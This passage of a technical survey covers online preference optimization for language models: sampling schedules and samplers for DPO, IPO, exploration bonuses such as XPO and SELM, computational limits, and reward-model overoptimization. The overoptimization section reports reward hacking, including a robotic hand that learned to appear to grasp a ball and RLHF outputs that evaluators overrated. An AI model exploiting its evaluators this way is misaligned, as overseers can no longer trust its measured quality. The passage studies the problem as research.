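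Kim and colleagues turn this into a schedule in which the batches shrink by a constant factor each round, followed by one large final batch. If C(r) grows somewhat faster than r², as e^(2r) does beyond a certain radius, the total is on the order of the first batch plus the last. With equal batches, the total has an additional factor of ln(R/ε). The shrinking schedule also reduces the number of rounds to about ln R, whatever the final precision.

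The schedule depends on the unknown distance to π⋆, so nobody can calculate it for a real model. But it suggests that splitting a labelling budget equally among rounds is wasteful, and that the first round is a bad place to cut labels.

### When two samples are too similar

A coefficient near 1 means that the features vary about as much under the current policy as under π⋆, but they may vary very little under both, so a pair of responses may still be uninformative. In the first section's example with rewards of 2 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy writes the better response 99.98% of the time. Once the current policy does the same, only about one pair in 2,750 contains both responses. The other pairs compare a response with itself. This lack of variation makes λ small in the theorem, which increases the number of comparisons required.

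In real text, two samples almost always differ in wording, but they may still make the same points equally well. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, give a formula for how much information a comparison provides. For a pair with reward gap Δ, it is

σ(Δ) · σ(−Δ) · g gᵀ,

where g is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards with respect to the model's parameters. The product σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) is the variance of the label. It equals the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, so it falls from 0.25 for equally good responses to 0.045 for a gap of 3. The most informative pairs are therefore close in quality but differ in ways that affect the parameters. Two near-copies have the maximum label variance, but g is close to zero, so the comparison provides almost no information.

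Some of this loss is harmless, because if the policy is already close to π⋆, small errors in rare responses have little effect on its average reward. Kim and colleagues can remove the dependence on λ by taking half of the samples from a specially designed distribution, a form of deliberate exploration.

### Choosing how to sample each pair

Online DPO usually samples both responses from the current policy in the same way. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, ask whether sampling them differently would make training converge faster. They study a small problem in which each response has its own score, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every gradient is exact, as if the learner had unlimited labels. They measure error as the difference between the true reward gap of two responses and the gap that the policy implies.

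If both responses are sampled uniformly from all possible responses, the error is provably at most 0.588^T after T gradient steps. In one example with three responses, uniform sampling cannot do fundamentally better than shrinking the error by a constant factor per step.

This happens because the DPO gradient does not correct all errors at the same rate. For each pair it is proportional to σ(true gap) − σ(implied gap), which is roughly the error multiplied by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. The slope is lower for wide gaps, so training corrects those more slowly. Sampling a pair in proportion to 1 divided by the slope compensates exactly, and for a gap z this quantity is

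1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

The right-hand side shows how to build the sampler. Uniformly sampled pairs provide the constant 2. The exponential terms come from pairs in which one response has probability proportional to e^r and the other has probability proportional to e^(−r), so one tends to be good and the other bad. With rewards between 0 and 1, the pair with the widest gap appears only 27% more often than a tied pair. Yet with the right step size, this sampler eliminates the slowly shrinking part of the error.

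This sampler requires the true rewards. The practical version replaces them with the policy's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), and has an error of at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps this bound is about 0.0000002, compared with 0.07 for uniform sampling.

The advantage depends on exact gradients. Shi and colleagues prove that with noisy gradients, the mixed samplers reach an error proportional to the noise after a short time. In this case, the version based on implied rewards also needs an extra step that rejects some pairs. They have no lower bound for uniform sampling with noise, so their theory doesn't establish how much of the advantage remains. Kim and colleagues also object that giving each response its own score is unrealistic when there are many prompts and responses.

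Nobody can sample uniformly from all possible texts, so for language models Shi and colleagues sample some pairs from the current policy π and construct the others differently. In those pairs, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2), where π_ref is the reference model, and the other from one proportional to π^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2). The first distribution amplifies the changes training has made so far, and the second partly reverses them. Mixing the two models' scores for each next token approximates both distributions.

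They tested this sampler over three rounds on two sets of prompts, using a reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. On the Safe-RLHF prompts, the sampler's win rate against the initial model was 80.7%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary on-policy pairs and 73.3% for pairs from π_ref. On the other set, the win rates were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%. Most of the gain over π_ref therefore comes from sampling from the current policy, and the more elaborate sampler adds 2.4 points on the first set and 0.9 on the second.

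Feng and colleagues arrive at nearly the same sampler from a different starting point. The DPO loss measures how well a policy predicts labels, but training is meant to increase J, the true reward minus the KL penalty. With ordinary on-policy pairs, the direction that reduces the loss fastest is generally not the direction that increases J fastest. PILAF samples both responses from π half the time. Otherwise it samples one from a distribution proportional to π · (π/π_ref)^β and the other from one proportional to π · (π/π_ref)^(−β). Feng and colleagues prove that for the exact form of this scheme, the two directions agree up to a second-order error, because the sampling again cancels the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. They also prove that, regardless of the reward function, the shortfall in J is of order d/n as n grows, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons.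 This result is asymptotic, so it does not establish how many comparisons the learner needs before the rate applies.

PILAF was tested on Llama-3.1-8B with Anthropic's public prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, again using a reward model as labeller and judge. In the iterative setting, the policy writes a new pair of responses to every prompt, and the reward model labels all the pairs before training on them begins. The comparison covers only the second round. In the online setting, new pairs arrive at every training step.

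| Sampler | KL, iterative | J, iterative | KL, online | J, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the current policy | 35.2 | −13.68 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implied reward | 32.4 | −13.37 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| One from the current policy, one from π_ref | 22.9 | −12.80 | 16.5 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | 25.0 | −12.30 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

PILAF has the highest J in both settings. In the online setting, its reward is almost the same as ordinary sampling's (−4.88 against −4.96), so nearly all of the improvement comes from staying closer to π_ref. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation on average, because some responses require running both models, but each pair needs the same number of labels.

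Another way to save labels is to generate several responses and label only the most promising pair. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares strategies for selecting that pair in online DPO, holding the prompts, initial policy and labelling budget fixed, and finds that they do little better than choosing a pair at random.

In the first round, when π equals π_ref, the samplers of Shi and Feng and their colleagues are identical to ordinary sampling, so the initial batch is no more likely to contain a response that π_ref rarely generates. In later rounds, they make better use of what the policy has learned.

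### When sampling changes the target

In the analysis of Kim and colleagues, the sampling policy affects how quickly the learner finds π⋆ but not what π⋆ is. This result depends on the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, drop that assumption and study IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss. Even with unlimited data, the policy that IPO learns depends on the sampler, because IPO raises the probability of each response according to its average win rate against the sampled responses.

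Suppose response A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B always beats C. If the three responses appear equally often in the data, B has an average win rate of 66% and A only 51%, so IPO ranks B above A even though A beats both of the others. If C makes up less than 2% of the samples, IPO ranks A first. Chen and colleagues prove that every fixed sampling distribution fails in this way for some set of preferences, but that when one response beats every other, a distribution suited to the preferences can always make IPO rank it first. The distribution they construct samples preferred responses more often, as a well-trained policy would.

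On-policy sampling can also make the policy too extreme. Let responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −5 under the Bradley-Terry model, with β = 0.1 and a π_ref that gives all three equal probability. If 90% of the samples are C and 5% each are A and B, then A and B both win nearly all their comparisons, and IPO makes the policy favor A over B by odds of only 1.3 to 1. If half the samples are A and half are B, the odds rise to 10 to 1. The preferences are the same in both cases, but A's and B's win rates against the sampled responses differ more in the second.

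Over several rounds, this effect can reinforce itself. Chen and colleagues model training in which both the sampler and the reference policy gradually follow the learned policy. When updates are large and most samples come from the current policy, circular preferences can make the policy keep oscillating. Preferences with a strong, consistent ranking can make it collapse onto a few responses. They find similar behaviour for DPO and identify settings in which training is guaranteed to converge. Mixing in samples from another source and updating the reference more slowly both weaken the feedback.

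## Searching for responses the model rarely produces

Online DPO improves its data by sampling from a better policy each round, but it cannot learn that a response is good before sampling that response. Xie and colleagues use an example with two responses to show how long this can take. Response A has reward 1, response B has reward ½, and π_ref writes A with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is about 8% for β = 0.05 and about one in 270,000 for β = 0.01. In both cases, the best policy writes A more than 99.9% of the time.

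In each round, the current policy generates one pair of responses. If both are B, the two log ratios in the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is the same for every policy and its gradient is zero. The policy then stays at π_ref, and the next round has the same small chance of producing A. The probability that A never appears in ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds is more than a third, and in that case the policy's J stays at least ⅛ below the maximum throughout. This number of rounds is about 6 for β = 0.05 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01. Even after A appears alongside B, it wins only 62% of such comparisons, so the learner needs several of them.

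The proof requires β to be below about 0.087, which excludes the common default of 0.1. However, the argument depends on the ratio of the rewards to β, so if A's reward were 10 and B's were 5, β = 0.1 would also give 134,000 rounds.

This failure is consistent with the fast convergence of online DPO in the previous section, because that theorem applies only when each batch exceeds a coverage threshold, which can be exponential in 1/β. In the example with β = 0.01, a batch of 1,000 pairs has a 0.7% chance of containing A, so the policy will probably sample many batches before its coverage improves. Kim and colleagues' theorem includes the same initial sampling requirement, and they object only that the two-response example does not show how quickly the error falls afterwards.

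### Optimism

Exploratory Preference Optimization, or XPO, is the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose to avoid the initial cost. In each round, the current policy writes one response, π_ref writes the other, and a labeller compares them. The algorithm adds the pair to those from earlier rounds and chooses the next policy by minimizing

DPO loss + α · Σ log π(ỹ).

The sum runs over all responses ỹ sampled from π_ref so far, and α is a positive number. Lowering the probability of these responses makes the added term smaller. Some of the cautious methods for fixed datasets use the same term with the opposite sign, which keeps the policy close to familiar responses.

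Suppose the first pair in the two-response example is B and B. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so the added term determines which policy is chosen, and it favours policies that produce A. The next pair will almost certainly consist of A from the current policy and B from π_ref. If A is better, further comparisons will tend to confirm it. If A is worse, it will lose most of them, and the DPO loss will eventually outweigh the added term. This is an example of optimism in the face of uncertainty, the principle that a learner should act on the most favourable hypothesis that fits the data, because it will either receive the reward or learn that the hypothesis was wrong.

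It may not be obvious why avoiding π_ref's responses amounts to optimism about rewards. Any policy π is the best policy for some implied reward r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) + V, where V is the highest J that anyone could achieve if r̂ were the true reward. Averaging this equation over samples from π_ref gives

V − E_ref[r̂] = β · KL(π_ref || π).

The left-hand side is the improvement over π_ref that would be possible under r̂. The right-hand side equals −β · E_ref[log π] plus a constant. So among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the added term selects the one whose implied reward allows the largest improvement.

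The choice of policy that supplies the second response also matters. If both responses come from the current policy and that policy produces only A, every comparison is between A and itself, which gives no evidence about whether A beats B. Xie and colleagues state that sampling both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration when β is small, even if π_ref has good coverage. Their theory allows the second response to come from other policies, including any fixed policy or a uniform mixture of all the policies so far.

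### Coverability and the guarantee for XPO

The guarantee for XPO replaces coverage by π_ref with coverability, which is the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data source could achieve:

C_cov(Π) = min over μ of [max over π in Π and over y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x)].

Here Π is the set of policies that training can return, and μ can be any data source. For a single prompt, C_cov is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability any policy in Π gives the response. In the two-response example, Π contains only π_ref and the best policy, so C_cov is at most 2, while the density ratio between the best policy and π_ref reaches about 270,000 at β = 0.01.

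If Π contained a thousand policies that each always wrote a different response, C_cov would be 1,000. If it contained every possible distribution over texts, C_cov would equal the number of texts, and the guarantee would be worthless. Coverability is small only when there are few candidate policies or they have a lot in common.

After T comparisons, the best policy that XPO has found falls short of π⋆ by at most a constant times

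(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

R_max is the range of the rewards, V_max/β is a limit on the log density ratios of the candidate policies, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The bound has no factor exponential in 1/β, which makes it much better than anything online DPO can guarantee when β is small and π_ref has poor coverage. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that Π contains π⋆, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss in each round. XPO also has to identify the best of the policies it has produced, and Xie and colleagues suggest using validation data to do this.

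### XPO on a language model

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had received only supervised training. They ran three rounds, each with new prompts and two responses per prompt, and used a preference model to compare the responses. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0, which is DPO repeated in large batches. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for length), Arena-Hard (difficult user questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

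| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.1% | 9.4% | 73.5% |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.3% | 19.2% | 77.8% |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1% | 18.7% | 76.6% |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.7% | 20.1% | 72.1% |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.7% | 23.2% | 75.5% |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.3% | 24.9% | 72.9% |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4% | 27.2% | 76.0% |

XPO scores about two points higher on both chat benchmarks and three points higher on mathematics. But Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift the chat win rates by three or four points, so the differences may be due to chance.

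The experiment also used a different algorithm from the one in the theorem. The current policy generated both responses, despite theoretical reasons against it. α fell from 0.00001 in the first round to 0.000005 in the second and zero in the third, so the last round had no optimism term.

The table also includes results for a model from earlier work, trained on the best and worst of eight sampled responses per prompt. Sampling more responses is a cruder way to find rare ones than XPO's optimism term, but this model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval (31.7%) and GSM8K (78.6%). It scored lower on Arena-Hard (23.1%).

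### Other exploration bonuses

In *Self-Exploring Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) derive almost the same loss in a different way. They begin with a reward model that should fit the comparisons and also give a high reward to the response it scores highest. If two reward models fit equally well, this criterion selects the one that predicts an excellent response outside the data, and labelling that response then tests the prediction. Replacing the reward with the one implied by a policy gives their method, SELM, which is DPO with a penalty on the log probability that the policy assigns to π_ref's responses.

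Zhang and colleagues argue that the penalty is selective because it lowers the probability of responses with low implied rewards. In their proof, these responses come from a policy that minimizes the implied reward while staying close to the current policy in KL divergence. That policy is exactly π_ref. The penalty therefore lowers the probability of whatever π_ref generates, good or bad, and only the comparisons distinguish good responses from bad ones.

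SELM splits a fixed dataset into three parts and uses one per round. For each prompt, the latest model writes one response, a small reward model called PairRM ranks it against the two responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three form the training pair. The latest model then becomes the new reference policy, a step that Kim and colleagues advise against because it lets preferences compound over rounds. The baseline follows the same steps without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings for the baseline, then reused them for SELM. The table shows the results after three rounds on UltraFeedback.

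| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | MT-Bench | Average of six academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Iterative DPO | 22.2% | 7.46 | 58.4 |
| | SELM | 24.3% | 7.61 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Iterative DPO | 33.2% | 8.18 | 64.8 |
| | SELM | 34.7% | 8.25 | 65.0 |

The paper's reported gains of 16 and 12 points on AlpacaEval are relative to the starting models. Iterative DPO accounts for most of these gains, and the penalty adds about two points for Zephyr and 1.5 for Llama. After the second round, SELM was still slightly behind iterative DPO on AlpacaEval with both models. When α was small, SELM behaved almost exactly like iterative DPO, and when α was large, it became too optimistic and less effective.

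These tests measure general chat quality and academic ability. The theory predicts a large advantage when training finds good responses that the starting model almost never wrote, and the tests do not measure how often that happened. A small gain on AlpacaEval therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theory.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof of the SELM paper's theorem follows the XPO proof. The theorem applies to a version of SELM that is closer to XPO than the one they tested. The number of rounds it requires grows with e^(2R_max), but the paper defines R_max as a limit on log(π/π_ref), without the factor β. Taken literally, this definition makes e^(2R_max) the square of the largest density ratio, so the guarantee is weak where π_ref has poor coverage. If the definition was meant to include β, the bound is similar to XPO's.

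The cautious method of *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, or VPO, also has an online version with the opposite sign. This version fits a reward to the comparisons while favouring rewards under which a high value of J is achievable. The paper proves a guarantee for it too, then tests both versions and reports improvements on TL;DR summarization and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Xie and colleagues point out that VPO's online guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in known features, and that it depends exponentially on the KL parameter, while their own guarantee does not.

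| Method | Guarantee for the online setting | Compared with DPO without a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Depends on coverability, not exponentially on 1/β | About 2 points higher on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard |
| SELM | Uses the XPO proof, with a weaker bound if read literally | 1.5 to 2 points higher on AlpacaEval |
| VPO | Linear rewards only, with an exponential dependence on the KL parameter | Improvements reported on TL;DR and ARC-Challenge |

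The factor e^(2R_max) in the XPO guarantee is a separate problem. Xie and colleagues regarded it as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, but *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that it reflects a real limitation of earlier algorithms, not just a loose proof, and presents SE-POPO as the first algorithm to avoid it. The factor matters in practice because one response often beats another almost every time, which implies a large R_max under the Bradley-Terry model.

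Comparing a response with a much weaker opponent reveals little about exactly how good the response is. A response that is 6 points better than its opponent wins 99.75% of the time, and one that is 6.5 points better wins 99.85% of the time. A labeller would have to compare such pairs thousands of times to detect the half-point difference. Against an equally good opponent, the same half point raises the win rate from 50% to 62%. In the standard version of XPO, π_ref writes one response of each pair, so the comparisons become more one-sided and less informative as the policy improves. An online learner can choose closer opponents, but this does not remove the exponential factor from the offline guarantees, because a learner with a fixed dataset has no such choice.

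### Designing the comparisons before training

A bonus encourages exploration indirectly, by changing the policy that generates the responses. Kim and colleagues instead propose working out in advance which responses would be most informative. In each round, half the samples come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution called the preferential G-optimal design. They prove that two rounds are enough, with a batch size that does not depend on π_ref's coverage or on how much the features vary under π⋆.

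The design builds on a classical idea from the statistics of experiments. If the reward is linear in d known features, an estimate of it is least reliable for responses whose features are unusual compared with those in the data. The algorithm measures how unusual a response is by the squared distance of its features from the average, divided by the variance in that direction. For each prompt, it finds the distribution over responses that minimizes the largest value of this measure. A 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz implies that under the best distribution, the largest value is always d.

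In the earlier example, the three responses contain zero, one and two correct facts. Sampling from π_ref gives the third response a value of about 9.7, because its two facts are far above the average of 0.41 and the variance is only 0.26. The design instead samples the first and third responses equally often and never samples the second. The average and variance are then both 1, and no response has a value above 1. The learner measures how much a correct fact is worth by comparing the first and third responses, no matter how rarely π_ref writes the third.

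A second optimization sets how often to use each prompt, since some prompts are more informative about the shared feature weights than others. With this design, the first round produces a policy that covers π⋆ well, and the second round's samples from that policy reduce the remaining error. Each round needs on the order of d · R²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features, R bounds the length of the weight vector and ε is the error under π⋆. With ten features, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 100,000. For the same R, the coverage coefficient could be as high as 485 million.

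However, the design requires knowing the features beforehand and solving a separate design problem for every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether this per-prompt work can be avoided. Each problem also covers all possible responses, which is manageable for three responses but not for all texts of a few hundred words. The paper's experiments test on-policy DPO and methods that learn directly from a reward model, but not the design.

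### The computational limit set by the base model

XPO also has a computational problem, because the optimism term makes its loss non-convex, and the guarantee assumes that training finds the global minimum. The two-response example shows the difficulty. Suppose each response has its own score, the only pair so far is B and B, and β = 0.01. The global minimum is a policy that writes A, but at each step of plain gradient descent, the term raises A's score relative to B's by an amount proportional to π(A). While A is rare, this is almost nothing. If the step size times α is 1, it takes about 134,000 steps for A to become common. XPO has saved the labels, but this training run needs as many gradient steps as online DPO needed rounds. (An optimizer that enlarges small gradients could be much faster in this simple case.)

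Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this trade-off in general. They count the responses that receive a reward separately from the responses that the algorithm has to generate. Their setting uses numerical rewards, though they explain that their main algorithms extend to comparisons. The policies are linear in features, and the algorithm learns a response's features only by generating it.

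Good coverage is not necessary for a small number of labels, as XPO shows. But Foster and colleagues prove that it is necessary for a small amount of computation. Let C be the largest density ratio between π⋆ and π_ref. With rewards in a range of 1 and at least 1/β³ features, there are problems in which any algorithm must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate at least on the order of

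C or e^(1/(2β)), whichever is smaller.

For β = 0.05, the second number is about 22,000, and for β = 0.01 it is about 5 × 10²¹. This holds even for a single prompt and even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class.

In the proof, an algorithm must find a single good response that π_ref rarely produces. It can sample from π_ref about C times or search for a policy that produces the response more often. Searching for such a policy is no easier, because a policy is likely to produce the response only if its weights point in nearly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

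The same paper gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses few labels and comes close to this computational limit. It first generates many pairs from π_ref and sends a pair to the labeller only if the difference between the two feature vectors is unlike those it has already collected. In the two-response example, it discards every pair of Bs without using a label and finds a pair that contains A after about 134,000 pairs. It then fits a reward to the labelled pairs and explores further, ignoring the estimated reward wherever the collected pairs give too little information. To sample from the improved policy, it generates responses from π_ref and accepts each with a probability that increases with its estimated reward.

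The number of labels does not depend on C, but the number of generated responses is proportional to it. Generating 270,000 responses to find one good proof might be worthwhile for an important problem, but doing so for 60,000 training prompts would take 16 billion responses. Unlike an ordinary trained model, the result also needs on the order of C samples from π_ref to answer each new prompt.

Foster and colleagues prove that a better training loss cannot, in general, avoid this extra generation, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical puzzles. Their result covers every algorithm that explores only by sampling from policies in its own class, including online DPO, XPO and similar methods, whatever loss they use. In the worst case, no such algorithm can run in a reasonable time if the number of labels may grow only polynomially with 1/β and the number of features, even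 if the running time may include a factor exponential in 1/β. The proof encodes a puzzle in the features so that almost every policy writes a useless empty response, and finding a policy that writes anything else amounts to solving the puzzle. Real features are not built to encode such puzzles, so XPO's loss may be much easier to minimize in practice.

Exploring in smaller steps can reduce the running time, since a density ratio of 2 per token can become 2^H for a response of H tokens. Foster and colleagues give another algorithm whose running time depends on the ratio per token instead. It works backwards from the last token and collects beginnings of responses from which it can learn something new, so it does not rely on π_ref generating an entire good response by chance. The steps can also be larger than a token, such as a lemma in a proof.

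Zhan and colleagues found that good coverage at each token can leave a learner unable to improve, but their learner had only a fixed set of comparisons between whole responses. The learner here can return to any beginning it has visited and try a different continuation, so the two results need not conflict. The result also relies on a strong assumption that the best policy's choice of each token is linear in known features. A total reward that is linear in features does not guarantee this. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept because its other requirements are much higher than those of SpannerSampling.

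## Who labels the new comparisons

A person or a model has to label the new pairs, whether or not training includes a search for rare responses. When people label them, each batch adds information about what people prefer. Often, however, the labeller is a reward model trained on old pairs.

In the three-response example, the learned reward was one point too high for the third response. Only about 2 in 100 pairs from π_ref compare this response with a different one, but 18 in 100 pairs from the trained policy do. If the same reward model labels the new pairs, its labels repeat the error, so further batches cannot correct it.

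*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited old comparisons may not prevent such errors. A reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data. A different approximation may suit the current policy's responses better.

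For example, suppose that a response of ℓ hundred words has a true reward of 4ℓ − ℓ², which is highest at 200 words, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. From old pairs of 50-word and 100-word responses, it correctly learns that the longer one is 1.25 points better. It then scores a 300-word response 2.5 points above a 200-word one, although the longer response's true reward is one point lower. More pairs of 50-word and 100-word responses would not correct this error, because the line already fits them.

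### Overoptimization

When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its score under that model almost always rises. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how true quality improves only for a while and then often declines.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They used most of the 100,000 pairs it labelled to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

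If d is the square root of KL(π || π_ref), and a and b are constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold score is approximately

d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. With illustrative values of a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the gold score on the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a gain of 2.2 when the KL divergence is about 55 nats, and the gain returns to zero at about 400 nats.

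They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. More comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were barely better than chance. Passing over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, while four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. (Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.)

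Training without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of methods such as DPO.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

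s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof uses the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and that the best of N independent draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Nothing suggests that a response outside the comparisons is better than average.

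If p is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, which rules out generalization through shared features, and that the choice of pairs does not depend on anything learned about the rewards. On-policy sampling violates the second assumption, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

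### Retraining the reward model

The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough prediction of what fresh labels could achieve. Suppose that training proceeds in k rounds, each with a new reward model, that a and b stay the same, and that the distances covered in the rounds add up to d. Each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), for a total of

d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold score. If every round stops at its own peak, four rounds produce four times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

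*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy (410 million parameters) wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and a proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels. PPO then optimized the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. The paper compared three design choices, running nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

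| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the proxy | The latest batch, a sample of fixed size from all batches, or all batches in full | All batches in full worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward to optimize | The latest proxy, the mean or minimum of all proxies' scores, or a proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; the mean and minimum improved most with larger ones |
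| Starting point for the policy | π_ref, the previous policy, or an interpolation between a policy's weights before and after training | π_ref was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from π_ref. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances with all three ways of choosing the comparisons, provided that the policy restarted from π_ref. One of the three used only the latest batch, so its proxy learned from 1,000 comparisons, as in the first round. Its improvement therefore came from comparing responses that were more relevant, without a larger dataset. Using all batches adds the benefit of more data, since the last proxy then learns from 4,000 comparisons.

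Policies that continued from the previous round's policy did not recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Even with the best choices, improvements flattened after three rounds and some overoptimization remained. Gains therefore fell short of the predicted growth in proportion to the number of rounds, but the prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds, and they do not when each round restarts from π_ref. The gold model both labelled the pairs and defined true quality, so labels in a real project would be less reliable.

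To avoid collecting new labels for each round of retraining, Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old comparisons. They multiply the loss for each old pair by the density ratios of both its responses, so pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count more in training the reward model. In the three-response example, a pair of the first and third responses gets a weight of 90 × 0.083, or 7.5, about 700 times the weight of a pair of the first and second. They report better results than PPO and DPO on summarization and chat. Their error bound grows with the largest weight, which can be as high as the square of the largest density ratio. Reweighting also cannot add information about responses that appear in no pair.

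*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts an old reward model to the policy's current responses during PPO and reports faster training and higher true reward. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model using the policy's own responses. Its baselines include a frozen reward model and one that continues to train on static pairs, which controls for the effect of extra training.

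### People, reward models and language models as labellers

The choice of labeller involves a trade-off between cost and the kinds of error that training can tolerate.

| Labeller | Cost of a new comparison | Main source of error | Basis for judging unfamiliar responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High, and slow to collect | Disagreement and shared mistakes | They can read and assess the response itself |
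| Frozen reward model | Low | Extrapolation from old pairs | Similarity to responses in the old pairs |
| Language model as judge | Moderate, with no wait for people | Preferences that differ from people's | General knowledge from its own training |

Random disagreement between people averages out over many labels, but shared mistakes do not. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a similar result for text from Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF produced outputs that human evaluators overrated. New human labels therefore cannot correct a policy that has learned to exploit the evaluators' biases.

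A frozen reward model always gives the same response the same score, so rescoring a response reveals nothing about the model's error. A language model acting as judge may rate a good answer highly even if the old comparisons included none in that style. But its preferences may differ from those of the people the policy is meant to serve, and may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on signals from the same AI labeller can lead to overfitting. A different judge used only for evaluation could help detect this, unless the two judges have the same bias.

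### Fitting scores instead of labels

If the labeller is a reward model, turning its scores into random preference labels discards information. Suppose it scores one response a point above another. The gap can be read directly from the scores, but estimating it to within about 0.1 from random labels would take around 500 of them.

Reward distillation does this. For two responses sampled from the current policy, it minimizes

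[β log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)) − (r̃(x, y₁) − r̃(x, y₂))]²,

where r̃ is the reward model. The first two terms are the reward gap that the policy implies, as in DPO, and the last is the gap it should match. A related method, preference distillation, keeps the logistic loss but replaces the random label with its probability, so that a one-point gap gives a target of 73%.

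Kim and colleagues prove that the sampling error of on-policy reward distillation falls as 1/n, where n is the number of pairs per round, while that of online DPO falls as 1/√n. Making each batch a hundred times larger reduces the first error a hundredfold and the second tenfold. Like online DPO, distillation needs a batch large enough to overcome poor initial coverage. The proof also assumes that the policy class can represent r̃ exactly. If it cannot, the error falls only as 1/√n.

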